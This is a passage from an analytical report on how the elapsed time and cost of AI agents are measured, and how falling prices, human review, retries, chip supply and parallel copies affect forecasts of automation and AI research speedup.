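That result is out of date, and replacing it has been difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably underestimates the benefit of AI. Some participants ran several agents at once, so the researchers couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

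METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people using two different models, so no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows that the choice of model makes a large difference to a person's output, but it doesn't show how either group would compare with people working without AI.

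It also measures human time instead of total spending. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. Fable 5 reaches that result more cheaply only if it adds less than $540 to the bill for tokens and experiments.

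## Elapsed time and how to measure an agent's speed

Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of a task to its end. METR's Fable 5 pilot counted only the hours when people were actively working. Elapsed time also includes the periods when an agent runs tests, queues for a server or waits for someone to answer a question. A faster model shortens only some of these periods.

### Where the time goes

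An agent's elapsed time has five parts:

elapsed time = reading + (serial tokens / writing speed) + tools and tests + queues + waiting for people

A model reads faster per token than it writes, because a chip can process many input tokens in parallel, while each new output token depends on the ones before it. Serial tokens must follow one another. If an agent gives two files to two copies of itself, only the longer of the two outputs counts toward the serial total.

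Suppose an agent writes 400,000 serial tokens at 80 per second, and its tools run for 40 minutes. With reading and queues left out, a tenfold faster model has this effect:

| | 80 tokens per second | 800 tokens per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 83 minutes | 8 minutes | 10 |
| Writing and tools | 123 minutes | 48 minutes | 2.6 |
| The same, plus an hour's wait for a person's reply | 183 minutes | 108 minutes | 1.7 |

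The tools would still take 40 minutes even if the model were infinitely fast, so the speedup in the second row can never exceed 3.1. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Faster tools also matter more once the model is fast. Halving the tool time shortens the slower run by 16% and the faster one by 41%.

Reading time becomes important when an agent makes many short calls. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second but does little to shorten the wait before the first token. Suppose that wait is two seconds and the writing speed rises from 80 to 200 tokens per second. A call that writes 1,000 tokens then takes 7 seconds instead of 14.5, while a call that writes 100 tokens takes 2.5 seconds instead of 3.25.

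Usage limits on fast mode can also make a long run slower than expected from its settings. When a customer exceeds the limit, Anthropic's API refuses the request and gives a time to retry. Claude Code instead falls back to standard speed until the limit resets.

### Why faster tokens cost more

Providers can make each token cheaper by serving many users at once, but this eventually slows every user down. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the trade-off, beginning with a single chip:

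time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

chip time per token = time per token / b

N is the number of parameters in the model, p is the number of bytes each one occupies, B is how many bytes the chip reads from memory per second, C is how many arithmetic operations it does per second, and b is the number of users it serves together. The first term is the time to read the model from memory, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

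A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes 21 milliseconds to read from memory on an Nvidia H100, which limits each user to 47 tokens per second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and serves one user, a million tokens cost about $12. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds per user, so about 300 users can share each reading before anyone slows down, and the cost falls to about four cents. Adding more users after that slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

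Agents reach the slowdown much sooner, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's conversation. For Mistral Large 2, Erdil puts this data at 36 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, compared with 244 gigabytes for the model itself. The chip must therefore read 280 gigabytes to generate one token for a single such user, and 496 gigabytes to generate one token for each of seven. If memory is the bottleneck, going from one user to seven cuts each user's speed by 44% and the cost per token by 75%.

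A provider can also split the model across more chips, so that each reads a smaller share. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the exchanges take longer with more chips. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B is fastest on 48 H100s, at 122 tokens per second. A more economical setup with eight chips generates 61 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding can increase speed without a comparable rise in cost. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, discarding the first one it rejects and everything after it. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, a pass yields about three tokens on average. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at roughly the same cost per token, without changing output quality.

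Specialised chips can ease the memory limit by reading memory faster. Groq's chips can read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, but in the 2024 data that Erdil used, Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best provider on Nvidia hardware. Communication between chips probably explains much of the shortfall. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, so Erdil's absolute speed figures are dated, but the same trade-off applies to newer hardware.

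### Current speeds and prices

Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens per second at standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies that the standard is about 54. Six months earlier, OpenAI had needed a smaller model to pass 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026).

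Large speed gains don't require specialised chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to eight times the standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

The table compares fast tiers with the standard prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and with OpenAI's price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fast prices come from Anthropic's documentation and from OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* and *Flagship models*.

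| Service | Top speed, relative to standard | Price per million output tokens | Price, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5 times | $80 | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 8 times | $300 | 6 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast mode | – | $80 | 2 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | – | $120 | 3 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | – | $240 | 6 times |

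The price of speed has fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic first charged up to six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup, on Claude Opus 4.6. The cost of providing that speed may have fallen by a different amount. The planned doubling of the GPT-6.2 Ultrafast price shows how freely a company can set the premium.

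Whether the premium is worth paying depends on who is waiting. If Fable 5.2 writes the example's 400,000 tokens at an assumed standard speed of 80 per second, fast mode would save 50 minutes and add $16 to the cost of output, or about $19 per hour saved. With GPT-6 Astra at the same assumed standard speed, Ultrafast would save 73 minutes for $100, or about $82 per hour saved. Input also costs more on these tiers, so if output is half the bill, the figures double to about $38 and $165. For an engineer who earns $150 an hour and has nothing else to do while waiting, fast mode is still well worth the price, but Ultrafast costs more than the time it saves is worth.

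Switching to the fast speed partway through a run costs extra because Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so it charges the full input price for the whole conversation on the first fast request. For a conversation of 500,000 tokens with Fable 5.2, that charge is $8.

### Four ways to measure speed

The speed of a single attempt can mislead in the same way as its cost. The expected time to a correct result, if the agent makes independent attempts one after another, is:

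(time per attempt + time per check) / probability of success

Suppose agent A takes 20 minutes and succeeds 40% of the time, while agent B takes 35 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. If checking is instant, A needs 50 minutes on average to produce a correct result and B needs 44. If each check takes ten minutes, A needs 75 and B needs 56. Running attempts in parallel would shorten the wait.

An agent's speedup over a person is the person's time divided by the agent's. It depends on which person is used, since the maintainers of METR's software were many times faster than contractors. It also depends on whether the person's time includes hours off work. A person who starts a 16-hour task at nine on Monday morning and works eight-hour days finishes at five on Tuesday afternoon. An agent that also needs 16 hours finishes at one on Tuesday morning. Its speedup is 1 in working time and 2 in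 elapsed time.

Success within a deadline is the probability that the agent finishes in time with a correct result. If the agent in the first example is right 70% of the time and has a one-hour deadline, it scores 70% with the faster model and zero with the slower one, which needs 123 minutes. A small speedup can change the score greatly if the agent would otherwise finish just after the deadline, but it can have no effect if the agent would finish much earlier or later.

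The last measure concerns consistency. Median latency is the delay that half of all requests stay under, and slow-tail latency is the delay among the slowest few percent. An agent makes so many requests that a run will often include a slow one. If one request in 100 stalls, a run of 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one stall. If ordinary requests take 15 seconds and a stall adds ten minutes, the median request still takes 15 seconds, but the average run takes 35 minutes instead of 25.

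Advertised speeds usually describe the best case. OpenAI's price list offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode, but the model's latency guarantee is 80 tokens per second for 99% of traffic. The list has no latency guarantee for any GPT-6 model. Someone planning around a deadline needs the guaranteed speed more than the maximum.

### Why times from different servers don't compare

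GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 54 tokens per second or 750, depending on the hardware. Elapsed time therefore depends on the server and the day as well as the model. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, timed models on AMD processors, Intel processors and Anthropic's API, and warns readers to compare times only within one platform. Roig hadn't tuned any of the models for speed, and the systems for storing and moving data differed considerably. Even on one platform, some models needed a different version of the serving software to start.

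Evaluators can make their results more useful by publishing the parts of the total time separately. A reader who has the number of serial tokens, the writing speed and the tool time can estimate how long the same run would take on a faster server, which isn't possible from the total of 123 minutes alone. The estimate can still be wrong if the agent had a time limit, because on a faster server it might have used the extra time to try more things.

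### GDPval and the cost of review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is an early comparison of speed across many kinds of office work. Professionals in 44 occupations built tasks from their own work, and other experts in each field compared the models' results with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the main analysis, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes.

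GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, which implies about four and a half minutes per task. But experts preferred its work to the professional's only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated how long a job would take if a professional reviewed the model's attempt and redid the work whenever it fell short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

If a professional reviews one attempt by the model and does the task themselves when it isn't good enough, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the share of tasks on which the model wins, and H is the professional's time. For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speedup falls from 90, counting only the model's time, to 1.12. If the professional instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)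 / w, or about 291 minutes, for a speedup of 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup of model alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The fastest model made the whole job slower, because reviewing its poor work took more time than its rare successes saved. Review also reduced the cost savings. GPT-5 alone was 474 times cheaper than a professional, but with review it was only 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

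If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speedup with one attempt would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14. A win rate of 80% would have raised it to 2.1, and cutting the review to 30 minutes as well would have raised it to 3.5. These models are now more than a year old, so their win rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the arithmetic still applies to any work that a person has to check.

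Several of the assumptions count against the models. Unless experts prefer a model's work to the professional's, it counts as a failure, and the professional is assumed to start again from scratch. Yet when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. The calculation also includes no time for checking the professional's own work, and the review times come from experts grading for a study, which may take longer than an ordinary check.

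Other assumptions favour the models. The tasks came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, although experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic. The figure for repeated attempts assumes that retries are independent, which they often aren't. The true speedup could be well above or below 1.12, but review time alone rules out anything near 90, since even a model that won every time would reach only 3.6 if each review took 109 minutes.

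### Elapsed time in long agent runs

Li and colleagues' August 2026 comparison of seven models on research and engineering tasks also recorded elapsed time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were the quickest, averaging 66 and 70 minutes per task. Gemini took slightly less time even though it used nearly twice as many tokens, 6.0 million per task compared with 3.2 million for GPT-5.5. This can happen because most of an agent's tokens are usually input, which the model reads quickly, and because the companies' servers run at different speeds.

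Li and colleagues suggest that both models often stopped before their time ran out, so these short times are not clear evidence of speed. If only total time is counted, an agent that quits after an hour with a mediocre score looks faster than one that reaches the same score after 40 minutes and keeps improving. A fairer comparison would measure how long each agent took to reach a given score.

Every model took much longer on tasks that involved developing other models than on the rest. Training runs are a likely reason, since they add elapsed time while the agent writes nothing. The study has no human completion times, so it can't be used to compare the models' speed with people's.

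### When speed is a capability

Speed is part of an agent's capability when someone else sets the deadline. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password needs an hour to reach a company's customer records. A defending agent that takes 123 minutes to find and close the gap fails, however good its repair. With the faster model, the agent finishes in 48 minutes and succeeds. If the intruder also has a faster model, the attack may take less than an hour, which would reduce the defender's advantage.

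Acting first is also an advantage in markets, but the speed needed depends on the competition. At 750 tokens per second, a model takes a fifth of a second to write a 150-token answer. That is far too slow to compete with trading programs that react in microseconds, but much faster than an analyst can read a press release.

OpenAI suggests Ultrafast for diagnosing outages, spotting suspicious transactions and talking to customers. If an agent on a phone call has to write 300 tokens before it answers, the caller waits 5.6 seconds at 54 tokens per second and 0.4 seconds at 750. OpenAI says its engineers find likely causes of outages in a fraction of the time, but it gives no measurements and is selling the service. Jane Street, a trading firm that tried Ultrafast early, praised how it helped developers work but didn't mention trading.

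In other cases, speed is only a convenience. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and batch jobs. If an agent starts at six in the evening and an engineer reads the result at nine the next morning, it makes no difference whether the run took 123 minutes or 48.

Repeated work falls in between, because time saved in one round allows the next to start sooner. OpenAI's researchers often launch experiments overnight and review them in the morning, and the company expects Ultrafast to let them complete several rounds in a working day. Whether it can depends on how much of each round is spent on the model's writing and how much on running experiments. With a model 14 times as fast, a round with seven hours of writing and one hour of experiments would shrink to an hour and a half, while one with an hour of writing and seven hours of experiments would still take just over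 seven hours.

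## How cost changes forecasts of automation

A forecast of automation has to distinguish three dates. A task becomes possible when some AI system can do it, whatever the price. It becomes affordable when a system can do it for less than a person charges, and widely automated when most people who need it done use AI to do it. METR's trend in time horizons is evidence about when tasks become possible, but readers often use it to forecast the other two dates.

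### From possible to affordable

Let k be the cost ratio when a task first becomes possible, counting failed attempts. Let f be the factor by which the price of a fixed level of capability falls each year. After t years the cost ratio is k / fᵗ, which reaches one when:

t = ln k / ln f

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of an AI system that costs $50,000 to run the first time AI can copy the web interface of a complex economic model. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. If a person would charge $12,000, AI initially costs about 4.2 times as much (k ≈ 4.2) and becomes the cheaper option after about seven months.

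When k is below one, the formula gives a negative number, which means the task is affordable as soon as AI can do it. This would usually be the case if the 3% cost ratio from METR's successful runs held for real work.

When k is above one, the forecast depends heavily on the estimate of f. If AI starts at ten times the human price for a task (k = 10), it reaches the human price after one year if its cost falls tenfold each year (f = 10), but takes more than three years if its cost halves each year (f = 2).

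### How fast prices fall

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated f for Epoch AI from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score at each point in time. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual fall ranged from 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

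The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a system first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This early drop shortens the wait for buyers who face a high initial price. If the rate slows smoothly between those two points, a cost ratio of 100 falls to one in about 16 months, compared with almost 22 months at a constant rate of 13-fold a year.

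Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. For the models that offered the best value, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI had reported falls of 9- to 900-fold a year in March 2025, but it used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

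Economists have also built hedonic price indexes, which estimate how list prices relate to quality across all models on sale, then use that relationship to track the price of a constant level of quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives heavily used models more weight and finds that this price fell 71% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that it fell only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months.

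| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall (f) | Delay if k is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token, weighted by use | 3.4-fold | 22 months |
| Zhu | List price per token, all models | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

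The interval around Zhu's estimate is wide enough to allow delays from 2.6 to 21 years.

A buyer with one well-defined task can pick the cheapest model that does it, so the first two rows fit the delay formula better than the indexes do. Token prices can also leave out savings from shorter runs. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5.2 matched an eight-month-old result on the FrontierMath benchmark with about an eighth of the tokens. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

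Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task but couldn't establish one. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because the analysis applied token counts from summer 2026 to every earlier month and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

Still, 13-fold is probably too fast for general agent work. Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents. These estimates don't establish how much slower the fall is for agents.

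Buyers also have to switch models to benefit from falling prices, because the price of an existing model changes little. Zhu estimates that prices for models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes two popular models whose prices rose after a promotional launch.

Some of the fall in prices reflects business decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, or fivefold, in the summer of 2026 without changing the model. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may understate costs. Gundlach and colleagues partly address this by looking at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a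 threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, so technical progress alone should keep f at three or more for as long as it continues.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

When AI gets cheaper, buyers spend much of the saving on better models and bigger jobs. Suppose a company pays $4 each for 1,000 tasks that would take a person an hour. A year later those tasks cost $0.40 each, but a new model can also do eight-hour tasks for $32 each, and the company buys 1,000 of them as well. Its bill rises from $4,000 to $32,400, and the human work replaced grows from 1,000 hours to 9,000.

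*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that, across the market, the price at constant quality falls 71% a year, but the average price buyers pay per token falls only 17%. With that 17% fall, total spending rises whenever token use grows by more than about 20% a year.

The cost of running the leading models on a benchmark has also risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that it increased by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller in mathematics and software.

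### How far retries can stretch an agent

A buyer can use an agent on tasks longer than its time horizon by paying for retries. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of the human fee, retries are independent, and recognising a success costs nothing. The expected cost per success is then 3% of the fee divided by the probability of success, so the agent is cheaper than a person if it succeeds more than 3% of the time. The longest task that meets this threshold depends on how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

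Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every unit of work and can't recover from a failure. If n is the length of the task in time horizons, the probability of success is:

p = 2⁻ⁿ

If p is 3%, then n = log₂(1 / 0.03), or about 5, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon would break even on a 40-hour task.

The success rate falls more slowly with task length on METR's logistic curve. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e⁰·⁶, or 1.8. Those odds are even when a task is as long as the agent's time horizon, and about 32 to 1 when the success rate is 3%. The increase takes ln 32 / 0.6, or 5.8 doublings, which makes the task about 55 times as long (2⁵·⁸). The same agent would break even on a task of about 440 hours, or 11 working weeks.

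| Task length in horizons | Success, half-life model | Cost per success / human fee | Success, logistic curve | Cost per success / human fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 35% | 8% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31 times | 12% | 25% |
| 55 | almost zero | about 10¹⁵ times | 3% | 99% |

The two curves are similar near the horizon, where evaluators have most of their data, but differ widely at the low success rates that determine the break-even point. The logistic result is also sensitive to the slope: raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the break-even length from 55 horizons to 20.

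How much cheaper tokens help also depends on the choice of curve. If the cost of an attempt falls from 3% of the human fee to 0.3%, the break-even length rises from 5 to 8 horizons in the half-life model, and from 55 to about 820 on the logistic curve. So in the half-life model, a longer time horizon helps far more than a lower price.

There are reasons to expect either an exponential or a logistic curve. METR notes that if success requires completing a series of steps, the chance of success should fall exponentially with the number of steps, as Ord proposed. The logistic curve is standard in the statistics of exams, where questions differ in difficulty. The 80% horizons of real models provide a weak test. They were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The half-life model predicts a factor of about three, and a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts five. But METR calculated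 those horizons by fitting a logistic curve, so the test isn't independent.

### When the same task keeps failing

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can produce a flat curve even if the half-life model is right for each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 2.6 hours. On 20-hour tasks, it succeeds 25% of the time on the easier half and almost never on the harder half, for an average of 12.5%. A single half-life of 2.6 hours would predict 0.5%.

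A buyer who tries each task once benefits much more from the flatter curve than one who relies on retries. At 3% of the human fee per attempt, retrying would save 76% of the cost of hiring people for the 20-hour tasks if failures were independent. In this example, however, retries on the harder half of the tasks never succeed. A buyer who can't tell the harder tasks from the easier ones in advance does best by giving up after seven attempts and hiring a person. AI then completes 43% of the tasks, and the buyer saves 28%.

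The break-even lengths of 5 and 55 horizons can still be useful when retries never help. A buyer who makes one attempt and hires a person if it fails saves money whenever the chance of success is above 3%, the same condition as before. Near break-even, however, the agent completes only slightly more than 3% of the tasks, so people still do nearly all the work.

### What checking does to the calculation

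The half-life model and the logistic curve give closer break-even task lengths when a person must check each attempt. To save money, the chance of success then has to exceed the combined cost of the attempt and the check, as a share of the human fee. In OpenAI's GDPval study of office work, a review took about 27% as long as the task. If the review also costs 27% of the fee and the attempt costs 3%, the required success rate rises to 30%, and the break-even length becomes 1.7 horizons in the half-life model and 2.7 on the logistic curve.

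Missed errors have a similar effect. Suppose the check is free but passes 5% of bad results. At a 3% success rate, only 38% of the accepted work would be correct. If the buyer wants at least 90% to be correct, the agent has to succeed on about 31% of attempts, which again limits it to tasks about two horizons long.

Human checking also lengthens the delay before a task becomes affordable, because a reviewer's time doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. Let a be the initial cost of an attempt and c the cost of a check, both as multiples of the human fee. The delay becomes:

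t = ln(a / (p − c)) / ln f

Suppose an agent's attempt costs five times the human fee, succeeds half the time and needs a check that costs 20% of the fee. If token prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, the agent becomes cheaper than the human after 13 months. If the check costs 50% of the fee, no fall in token prices will make the agent cheaper.

Splitting a long task can make it much cheaper to automate. In the half-life model, a task ten horizons long costs 31 times the human fee if the agent has to finish it in one attempt. If a person can divide it into ten independent pieces and check each attempt for 10% of that piece's fee, the total falls to 26% of the human fee. Splitting helps less when the task is hard to divide, or when a later piece depends on details the agent learned during an earlier one.

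### Does cost delay automation or not?

Ord expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. Under the delay formula, if k is above one and grows by a factor of g each year, the delay grows by ln g / ln f years each year. If g is 2 and f is 13, the delay grows by about three months a year, and a capability trend that doubles every 3.6 months becomes an affordable trend that doubles every 4.6 months. With Zhu's much slower fall in prices, the affordable trend would double only every 8.5 months.

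The half-life model supports a more pessimistic version of the argument, in which cheaper tokens hardly matter and agents stay uneconomical on long projects until they become more reliable. This version holds only if agents cannot notice and repair their own mistakes, and buyers cannot split the work or reuse part of a failed attempt. Even then, change could be rapid if the horizon keeps growing, because each doubling of the horizon doubles the break-even length in hours.

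At the LessWrong reply's cost ratio of about 3%, k is far below one, so price causes no delay and extra spending can only bring automation dates forward. This assumes that real tasks have cost ratios similar to those of METR's tasks, that checking is cheap, and that models keep improving at low budgets. It also assumes that one buyer's extra spending doesn't raise prices for everyone else.

Ord's argument applies best to capabilities that first appear at very large budgets. Even for these, benchmark price estimates imply a delay of months or a couple of years, unless k is enormous. The reply's assumptions about real work are harder to defend.

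### Evidence from real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months, longer than the delay from a tenfold cost ratio when f is 13. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

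The comparison has weaknesses. The benchmark-based figures were converted from Epoch AI's general capability index, not measured directly by METR. Some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. Even so, METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because developers can train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score.

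Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In 2025, METR found that agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen than on software and reasoning tasks, a lag of about two years. A job that requires both kinds of work can't be fully automated until agents are good enough at the one they do worse.

But a longer or more expensive job isn't always harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price and the success rate of OpenAI's o1. Where price and success rate are unrelated, an agent saves the most money on the best-paid jobs, and neither break-even curve applies.

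There is little direct evidence on cost and outcome together. GDPval measured both, but the models it tested are now more than a year old. Zhu's data included scores for only eleven models on GDPval and twelve on the Remote Labor Index, another test designed to measure economically valuable work. Companies' own records would be more informative, but most enterprise prices are confidential, so outsiders can rarely match what a company paid for agents to the work it got.

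In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the survey under August 2026. The result shows that AI is replacing some paid labour, but not how much, or whether respondents saved money.

### Whether there are enough chips

One buyer can sometimes afford to automate a task even when there isn't enough computing power to automate it everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If algorithms also improve enough each year to triple the work the same chip can do at a fixed level of capability, the chips sold in a quarter can do 7.5 times as much of that work as those sold a year earlier.

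However, the rising costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggest that a run of the most capable models needs at least three times as much computing each year as the year before. If so, each year's new chips can support fewer such runs than the previous year's. Estimates of how many agents the world can run therefore depend heavily on the choice of model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, but only for agents that use cheap models.

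Demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In a shortage, an agent's price depends on what buyers will pay as well as on what it costs to run. An agent that does an hour of human work at a running cost of $4.50 could sell for much more if the alternative is a person who costs $150. The flat prices Zhu found in early 2026 are consistent with a shortage, but the price cuts that summer suggest competition was still strong, at least among cheaper models.

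A chip shortage also weakens the claim that extra spending can only bring automation forward. Suppose a provider has only enough chips for 1,000 ordinary runs a day, and a customer pays for ten runs at 50 times the usual budget. The customer may get a result that would otherwise have been impossible that year, but 500 ordinary runs have to wait.

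## How far copies and faster models speed up AI research

An AI company can use its own chips to run agents that do research. It has to choose between many slow agents and fewer fast ones, and it has to divide its chips between running agents and running experiments. Both choices affect how much AI can speed up AI research.

### Many copies or fewer fast ones

Suppose a company's chips generate 1,000 tokens per second, and an agent that writes 10 tokens per second works as fast as a skilled person. The company can run 100 copies at human speed or 10 copies at ten times human speed. Both options use the same number of tokens, but the fast copies will usually finish a project sooner. A hundred researchers don't complete a project a hundred times as fast as one, because they try some of the same ideas, wait for one another's results and spend time coordinating. The usual way to model this is:

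effective labour = s × N^λ

Here s is each copy's speed relative to a person and N is the number of copies. The exponent λ (lambda) is below one and sets the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four copies get through a project twice as fast as one. The same 1,000 tokens per second can then provide very different amounts of effective labour:

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
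| 100 copies at human speed | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 copies at 10 times human speed | 25 | 32 | 40 |
| 1 copy at 100 times human speed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table favours the fastest copies because it treats speed as free. In practice faster tokens cost more. If a fast service is a times as fast and costs p times as much per token, the same money pays for only 1/(ap) as many copies. Switching to it increases effective labour only if:

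λ < ln a / ln(ap)

The Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra is up to eight times as fast as the standard one at six times the price per token, so it is worth buying if λ is below 0.54. For the same money, it provides 15% more effective labour if λ is 0.5, 70% more if λ is 0.4, and 22% less if λ is 0.6. An AI company pays for chips rather than tokens, so its break-even point may be different.

The speed in the formula is how fast a copy finishes tasks, which can be much slower than how fast it writes. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, uses task speed to define a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much raw labour, or about 164 times as much effective labour (30 × √30) if λ is 0.5.

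### How well λ is known

Published values of λ are mostly educated guesses. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model discussed below, uses about 0.5 by default. In online discussions of such models, one participant chose 0.4 because it was roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and thought it came from studies of software projects. Another put the most likely value near 0.55.

A single value of the exponent λ may not work at every scale. If λ is 0.4, 1,000 researchers accomplish as much as 100 researchers who work 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But they also accomplish no more than one researcher who works 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Values of λ can also mean different things, since some people include a shortage of computing power for experiments in λ, while others model it separately.

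It is also unclear whether a value based on people applies to AI agents. Agents can share complete notes instantly, but copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Epoch AI argues that progress may depend on "parallelization technology", meaning methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's teams of agents are one example. In the past these methods have usually kept up with growth in the number of researchers, but they might not if the number of agents grows very quickly.

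### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster model helps an agent that waits for its tools, also applies to research that waits for experiments. If w is the share of a project spent waiting for experiments and s is the increase in speed on everything else, then:

project speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

If waiting takes up 30% of a project's time, researchers who think ten times as fast finish it 2.7 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed can make them finish more than about 3.3 times as fast.

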